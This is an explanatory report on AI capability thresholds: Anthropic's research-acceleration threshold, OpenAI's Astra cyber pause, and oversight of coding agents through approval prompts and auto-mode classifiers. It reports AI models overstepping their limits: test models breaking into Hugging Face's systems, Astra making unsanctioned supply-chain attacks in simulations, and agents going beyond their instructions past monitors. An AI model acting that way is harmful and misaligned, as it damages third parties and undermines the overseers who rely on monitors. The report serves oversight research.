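In July, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher giving a personal view, concluded that eight times as much code, if each line is as good as before, implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic. Others at METR disagreed, and the assumption about quality is a strong one.

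Even if Kwa's estimate was right, it would not have put Anthropic over the threshold, because of a clarification the company made in April. Version 3.0 had described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one, and some readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic replied that it meant AI progress, which is much harder to double. This was probably a clarification, as the company said, but if the threshold had referred to researchers' productivity and Kwa was right, Anthropic had already crossed it by the summer.

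### Less than two, or roughly two

Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models as of July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

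METR, which saw the private version, later calculated that one of the indicators in it implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair, because someone who read only the public version could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3.

Anthropic was also fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up of 2025, but believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then. This makes the second condition of the threshold awkward to apply. Suppose a company doubles its pace by hiring people and buying chips, and AI then gradually takes over the work of sustaining that pace. A graph of its pace would show one jump that AI didn't cause, followed by a steady line, even though people had handed over a great deal of work to AI during the steady period.

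In the autumn, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a prospectus describing the company's business and risks to investors. Anthropic filed three versions of the prospectus in 15 days. The table is based on Zinner's comparison of those versions and also includes two other documents from the same weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on acceleration or the threshold |
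|---|---|---|
| October 26 | First prospectus | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | The models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| November 9 | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
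| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected |

The last two entries are consistent, though they look contradictory, because one is about a single model and the other relies on the words "observe or expect" in the policy. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. A benchmark score measures a finished model, so by the time a run of scores shows faster progress, the research behind it is over.

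Anthropic also warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, and that people might find those processes difficult to understand and control. This warning clearly describes the danger of creeping delegation. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November 10 decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. US law makes companies liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, which may be why the plainest statement appeared in one.

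### How METR arrived at its estimate

On November 5, METR published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had given METR unusually good access, including metrics on how it trains its models, benchmark scores of unreleased models, forecasts, and interviews with staff. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at roughly twice the earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range for this speedup as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

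The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark results into one score. On this index, Anthropic's recent progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure depends partly on unreleased models, and an earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. People outside the company who followed its releases would therefore have had weaker evidence of faster progress than its staff did.

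An estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.3 to 3 can't show whether the company is above or below 2. More data would narrow the range, but by then the acceleration would have gone on for longer. The result also applies mainly to well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than choosing a good research question, while the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole.

People with much the same evidence therefore came to different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July 15 models had crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, who had seen only the public documents, thought by early November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

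Outsiders can't do much to settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the problem worse. But the public therefore has to trust METR's judgment, and METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

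### What meeting the threshold changed

The threshold itself doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything. The company's plan for this point includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and Risk Reports that outsiders review. It also planned to get better at attacking its own safeguards. Some of this work started early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company launched the security projects by April. On October 6, according to the same document, it met its goal of building an automated system that finds weaknesses at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. That was nearly three months ahead of the target date and five weeks before the company decided that it had met the threshold.

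It is less clear which formal obligations have begun. External review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. But the November 10 decision was about the company's rate of progress and the models it expects to build, so Anthropic has met the threshold without naming a model that has crossed it. This may not matter much yet, because Anthropic was already getting external reviews, but it could matter more if the company became reluctant to get them.

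On November 30 Amodei announced several delays, which some news coverage conflated. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers (the filters that detect dangerous requests) were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. And it had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft.

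Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to work on safety and security, after moving dozens of technical staff in the previous months.

Amodei's stated reasons for the delays concern safeguards and security rather than the research threshold, so the delays should not be treated as a direct result of the threshold. But they came only 20 days after the decision, and in the same essay Amodei asked lawmakers to limit the use of AI models to build more capable successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the industry needs to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", but rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. The acceleration seems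 likely to have contributed to the delays, though nobody outside Anthropic can be sure.

In February, Anthropic said it could no longer promise to pause, but it has now voluntarily done something close to that without waiting for competitors. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which is weak evidence against the view that a company can't afford to hold back alone. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic decides when it ends. Amodei said the company might extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

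In the essay, Amodei proposes slowing the process directly with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The wait would give people time to find problems in a model before it shapes its successor. But because the rule covers only significantly more powerful models, a series of modest upgrades might never trigger the wait, unless the rule adds them together as Anthropic's old testing trigger did.

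Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2 but kept version 3.4 as the current policy. The rules that apply beyond the threshold were therefore still the ones from July, three weeks after Anthropic met it.

### Late notice or early warning

Anthropic told investors that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, which supports the view that the threshold worked too late. If its models crossed the threshold by July 15, almost four months passed before the company said so. At double the usual pace, that is enough time for nearly eight months of normal progress. Some of the delay was procedural, since Risk Reports appear every three to six months and METR's review of the August report came out 16 weeks after the date the report covered.

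Better staff or more honest forecasts would not have removed all of the delay. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The signs were probably hard to read, since they surprised even well-informed outsiders whose job is to watch for such an acceleration.

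The case for calling it an early warning is that nothing terrible had happened. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even though it thought they might have crossed the threshold. An early warning should come while the danger is still small, and Anthropic had already started several of the planned safeguards. The threshold also gave METR a definite claim to check. Without the figure of two, there would have been no obvious reason to argue about 1.97, and the paragraph in the prospectus might not have been written.

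How early the warning was depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra points out that if it does, a simple extrapolation leads to AI far beyond human ability within a year. In that case, four months would be a large part of the time available. Such extrapolations often fail because a bottleneck appears, but METR had not found one, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

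On balance, the threshold seems to have worked as an early warning of catastrophe, though with less margin than Anthropic would have wanted. It was late as a check on delegation, because engineers had been handing over their coding since 2025 and the threshold began to register this only once the whole company's pace had roughly doubled.

Even this limited step depended on the words "or expect" in the rule. Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, and it based the November 10 decision on forecasts rather than observations. A rule limited to measured results might still not have been triggered. But forecasts leave a lot to the judgment of the company that makes them, and a less forthcoming company with the same numbers could have disclosed nothing on the grounds that 1.97 is less than 2.

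## OpenAI's critical cyber threshold and the pause of August 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work on Astra, an unreleased model, because it could not rule out that Astra had crossed a threshold for dangerous hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

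The August 2026 pause is probably the strongest recent evidence that a capability threshold can work. OpenAI acted on its cyber threshold within days, before any customer had the model, whereas Anthropic's research threshold took months to register an acceleration. But OpenAI also had a serious security incident the month before, so it's harder to tell how much of its response was due to the threshold.

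### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary safety policy, first published in December 2023. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two levels for cybersecurity. Both refer to "hardened" (well-protected) targets, and the higher level also refers to zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

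| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Secure the model, guard against misuse before outside release, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Develop zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for this level |

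The Critical level applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. That seems right for hacking capabilities, since a model that can break out of its test environment is dangerous even before release.

A critic objected in the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High level was vague and the Critical level sounded "extremely high". The critic pointed out that AI might greatly boost human hackers well before it automated their work.

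OpenAI also had not yet decided which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, 11 days after the Astra announcement, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Although OpenAI had set the threshold in advance, it worked out much of the response when it already had a powerful model.

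### What OpenAI paused and what it measured

OpenAI presented the slowdown as required by its framework, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused only the internal Astra activities that didn't yet meet a stricter set of security controls. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra's reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent, so that staff could interrupt risky activity.

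The pause was milder than the framework's requirement to "halt further development". OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, and that work could continue once it met the new controls. That is a reasonable reading, but OpenAI was interpreting its own rule in its own favour.

The first announcement gave few details of the tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating and gave more of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model rated High, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.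 In expert-led tests, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also found a large jump. The table gives the success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
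| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The FrontierCyber challenges use real software and hardware, so they are more than puzzles. Their difficulty labels look approximate, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones. The zeros show that Astra still had limits, but its success rate was at least double GPT-5.6 Sol's wherever either model succeeded at all.

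### The grounds for release

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the pause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the Critical level. The framework allows such a release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided that they did.

Its argument covered two dangers. One was that criminals would use Astra to attack others. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The refusal rate is less reassuring because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about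 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and an attacker would also have to get past separate filters and account checks.

The other danger was that Astra would attack something without anyone asking it to. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks in a simulation and checked whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions.

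Later evidence was less favourable. On September 28 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) notes that the safety document OpenAI published with the model records a real decline in how easily people can monitor its reasoning. Neither finding proves that the release was a mistake, since Astra also had other safeguards. But the threshold worked much better for identifying a dangerous ability than for deciding when the model was safe enough to release.

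### The AI Security Institute's test

On December 1 the institute published test results that support the Critical rating. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, reviewed its security design, and did not deliberately plant any way in, according to its report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

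Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

The test conditions favoured the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Switching off safeguards is normal when testing ability, and OpenAI's framework calls for it. The missing defenders and the extra access are more of a problem, because the Critical level refers to hardened targets, and a real one would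 usually have people watching for intruders. The test is therefore good evidence for the rating but not proof that Astra could break into a well-run company. It also came three months after the release, so it could only check OpenAI's judgment in hindsight.

### The threshold or the July incident?

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model, according to *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* (Tarre, 2026). Astra was not involved.

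On August 18 OpenAI announced a wider slowdown in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons. Readers can use it and the September 1 update to trace most of the measures to one or the other.

| Measure | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Immediate pause of research runs in which advanced models could run code or reach the internet | The incident |
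| Two-week pause in some training of the newest models, including some for Astra | The incident |
| Strictest security rules for all Astra work, with many tasks paused until they complied | The threshold |
| Monitoring of all Astra use with tools, not just training and tests | The threshold |
| Delay to the largest planned training run, until August 28 | Probably both |

The incident and the threshold both explain the slowdown. The incident seems to account for more of the general pause in training, and the threshold for most of the extra restrictions on Astra. This division is uncertain because the two causes probably influenced each other. Having just had to apologise for a break-in, OpenAI may have interpreted "cannot rule out" more cautiously than it would have a month earlier. And after July, it might well have tightened security around a much stronger model even without the framework.

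The incident is also evidence against the threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, so the Critical rules didn't apply to it. OpenAI's monitoring covered its internal coding agents and its most important training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. A better test of hacking ability would not necessarily have revealed this gap, which was in how staff were using the models. However, the break-in fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI had not designed the Critical level to prevent it.

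OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for training and tests with tools whenever a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In effect, it extended one of its stricter duties down to the capability level at which a problem had already occurred. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), whether or not the model has reached the Critical level.

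Still, the threshold gave OpenAI a reason to single out a model that had not yet harmed anyone and restrict it on preliminary evidence, which the incident alone could not have done.

### Why hacking suits a threshold and reliance doesn't

Hacking suits a capability threshold about as well as any AI risk does. Much of the danger comes from one ability, so testers know what to look for. They can also measure that ability in a simulated network before the model reaches the public.

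The jump between models also helped, because GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy and Astra always did, so almost any pass mark would have separated them. Nobody had to argue about whether 1.97 was close enough to 2, as METR and Anthropic did over the pace of research.

The underlying progress may be smoother than this suggests. The AI Security Institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer estimate implies nearly sixfold growth in a year, compared with just under threefold at the slower rate. With growth this fast, even a smooth trend produces large gaps between models released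 a few months apart. The threshold can still work if models improve in smaller steps, as long as hacking tests are repeated often enough, because each test measures everything a model can do and not just what it has gained since the last version.

Slow growth in reliance has none of these advantages. For the insurer that gradually hands its claims to an AI system, the danger depends on how many claims the system decides, how carefully staff check them and whether anyone could still do the work without it. The model's developer can't test for any of this before release, because it hasn't happened yet. No single month brings a jump like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Responding would also be harder, because OpenAI controlled Astra and could hold it back, but no one has similar control over the habits of every company that uses a model.

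OpenAI's criteria would make it difficult to include the risk from growing reliance on AI. The framework sets thresholds only for risks that can be measured with tests of a model's capabilities and whose harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Capability tests can't measure growing reliance. The harm might be impossible to remedy if people could permanently lose control of their institutions, but that is one of the least certain steps in the gradual disempowerment argument. In 2025 OpenAI moved AI persuasion out of the framework, partly because it thought many of the problems needed solutions at "a systemic or societal level", which could easily be said of reliance too.

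The framework requires a new assessment after a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as a major new feature. That requirement could cover a large expansion of access, but not a customer who uses the same features a little more each month.

The OpenAI threshold that comes closest to covering delegation is the one for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the Critical level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. By the time it could confirm such a pace, its researchers would have been handing over large parts of their work for months.

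## Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and acts on a person's computer, for example by editing files, running commands and installing programs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long defaulted to showing the user each command or file change and waiting for approval before going ahead. Users can loosen this a little at a time. Clicking "don't ask again" ends the prompts for one kind of command, a line in a settings file can end them for a whole group of commands, and a separate mode turns them all off.

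Each of these choices is a small delegation, and none of them changes the model, so they can't trigger a capability threshold. Coding agents also record what users do, which makes them one of the few places where anyone can measure creeping delegation directly. They are no longer a niche product. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey 31% of developers said they used AI agents, and in a smaller follow-up in April 2026 59% did.

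### A gradual rise in auto-approval

The main source, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), analysed millions of interactions. Some came from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. Others were single actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and the company can't link these actions into sessions. Claude made the judgments the analysis needed, such as how complex a task was, because privacy rules kept staff from reading the conversations.

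People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The rise was gradual, and Anthropic thinks users were slowly coming to trust the tool. That is plausible, but the study counted only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others to turn off approval prompts from the start. Some of the rise may also come from users eventually changing a default they never liked.

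Anthropic also timed each "turn", which runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, so someone tracking only typical use would have missed this increase.

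The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that new users changed the mix (the number of users doubled by mid-February) and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. So delegation doesn't always increase, and three months is a short time for judging a trend.

The growth was smooth across model releases, which is the most important finding for threshold rules. If better models had been the whole cause, there should have been a jump at each release. Testing a new model before release shows a company what the model can do, but users here seem to have given more and more freedom to models that had already passed their tests. Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people allowed them, which leaves room for delegation to grow even if AI progress stopped.

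Later data, however, show that a new model can cause a jump in the length of the longest turns, though most of the increase faded within weeks. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used Claude Code records from companies that use its analytics service. The longest turns held steady at around 70 to 100 minutes with the model Opus 4.6, then rose above 150 minutes with its successor, Opus 4.7, before settling near 90. Jellyfish also found that some very long turns consisted largely of waiting for automated tests to finish, so turn length is a rough guide to how much an agent did unsupervised.

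Who makes the decisions is probably a better guide. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions, and a typical session had about four rounds of instruction and work, which makes roughly 40 actions to check. People who knew their subject well delegated more at a time, with about 12 actions per instruction compared with five for novices.

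### Do people read the prompts?

A developer who keeps permission prompts on may still be delegating the checking to the agent by approving requests without reading them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue.

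The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review requests, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are able to say no. But people can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

An experiment in the August account provides much better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded what the tester did. Approving the command ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

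Testers missed 83% of the dangerous prompts even near the start, whereas in the insurer example the share of errors that staff missed rose from 5% to an invented 50%. Fatigue made the testers worse, but most of the failure came before they had much time to get tired. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably made them more careless than a developer with a real codebase. Unless the vendor placed the dangerous prompts at random, some of the decline could also reflect differences between the testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

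Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference is small enough to be chance. Reviewing the code can miss harmful actions, because an agent can delete data or read a file of passwords and still produce a good program.

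In the survey, people who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve actions with less scrutiny and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Even among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Perhaps heavy users both hear more stories and click through more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, though people seem to have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

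Uninformative prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. If a prompt shows only a script's name, for example, the user approves the script's contents without seeing them.

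The problem extends beyond programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studied people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond their instructions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that the 113 participants explicitly approved most of the agent's overreaching actions. Letting people write their own rules in advance blocked less overreach than asking them each time or having a model review the actions.

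Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, caution designers that a tired person's tenth "yes" may not express a preference. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as permanent permission. The "don't ask again" button carries much the same risk.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were very broad. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts turned off entirely. The spread of these rules is a clear example of creeping delegation, since each one was a small convenience for one person.

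### Why it costs so much to keep people checking

There is an economic reason to expect this, so laziness may not be the whole explanation. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a model by two of the school's professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. They argue that the rarer an AI system's failures are, the more an organisation has to pay people to keep looking for them.

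Suppose the insurer pays a bonus for every file that turns out to be correct. Reading a file properly costs an employee effort worth $1 and catches any error. If the AI gets one file in ten wrong, reading raises the employee's chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make reading worthwhile. In general:

Smallest bonus that works = cost of checking ÷ AI's error rate

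The bonus has to be $100 if the AI makes one error in 100 files, and $1,000 if it makes one in 1,000. The insurer also pays it on nearly every file, because nearly every file is correct whether or not anyone read it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that when pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero, however the bonus is designed.

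The proposed remedy is to plant errors on purpose. If 5% of files contain a planted error and catching one earns an employee $20, reading a file is worth $1 on average, however good the AI becomes. The planted errors have to look like natural ones, or employees will learn to spot them and ignore everything else. The experiment with the 1,053 testers used planted errors to measure attention, and an employer could presumably also use them to maintain it.

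The model assumes that people care only about effort and reward. Many developers take pride in their work and have reason to protect their own files without any bonus. But the arithmetic still applies to them. If one prompt in 10,000 would cost a developer $500, reading each prompt is worth only five cents, and a few seconds of a programmer's time costs more than that. Clicking through may therefore be reasonable for the individual, even when the loss would fall mostly on an employer or its customers. Kahn saw the same kind of problem in Ithaca.

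The same model implies that a company that makes its agent more reliable also gives users less reason to supervise it. Wharton suggests that organisations do better with AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know which tasks to check.

### Handing the check to a classifier

Anthropic responded with "auto mode", which relies on a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) rather than the user's attention to decide whether each risky action may go ahead. Routine steps such as reading a file or editing the project's own code skip the check. For other actions, a quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to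 asking the user for approval.

Anthropic has published these error rates for the full classifier:

| Test | Number of actions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real cases of an agent going beyond its instructions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |

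Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from actions agents really attempted. It is also the least certain figure, since it is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it.

The classifier is a large improvement on human approval. It stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The testers missed about eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, so agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions before as many got through as under human approval. According to Anthropic, teams in auto mode complete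 about 25% more code changes, which is far less than an eightfold increase.

The comparison is with a typical user, though. Someone who reads every request carefully may well do better than a classifier that misses one in six real cases, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic is also testing its own product against the alternative it wants to retire.

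Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, and in October Anthropic said it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic staff told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone there already used it (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Changing a default is a single, visible decision that affects many people, so a rule about usage could have required a review of it. But most of the delegation it made official had already happened, because users had been approving prompts without reading them for months. Anthropic found this out only because it measured their behavior.

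It is still hard to say whether any of this reduces harm. The February study measured autonomy and didn't follow up on what went wrong. It estimated that only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents were irreversible, but that is still 8,000 in every million. In August, Anthropic compared sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is some evidence, but a model graded the harm, the sessions came only from users who had agreed to share their data, and users chose their own mode. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often harm occurs overall.

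### Supervision in another form

In its February study, Anthropic interprets the rise in auto-approval more favourably. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. If people were simply losing interest, they should have interrupted less. On this view, the way they supervise has changed: beginners approve every step and seldom need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something looks wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they worked this way.

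Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps, but it means that part of the supervision depends on the system being supervised.

This reading is surely right in part, because the number of actions a person approves is a poor measure of oversight, but interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they look. When Anthropic sorted users' reasons for interrupting, the largest group, 32%, was supplying missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Of the surveyed developers, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People interrupt mainly to get the work they wanted, so they may not notice a harmful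 action that doesn't get in the way of the task.

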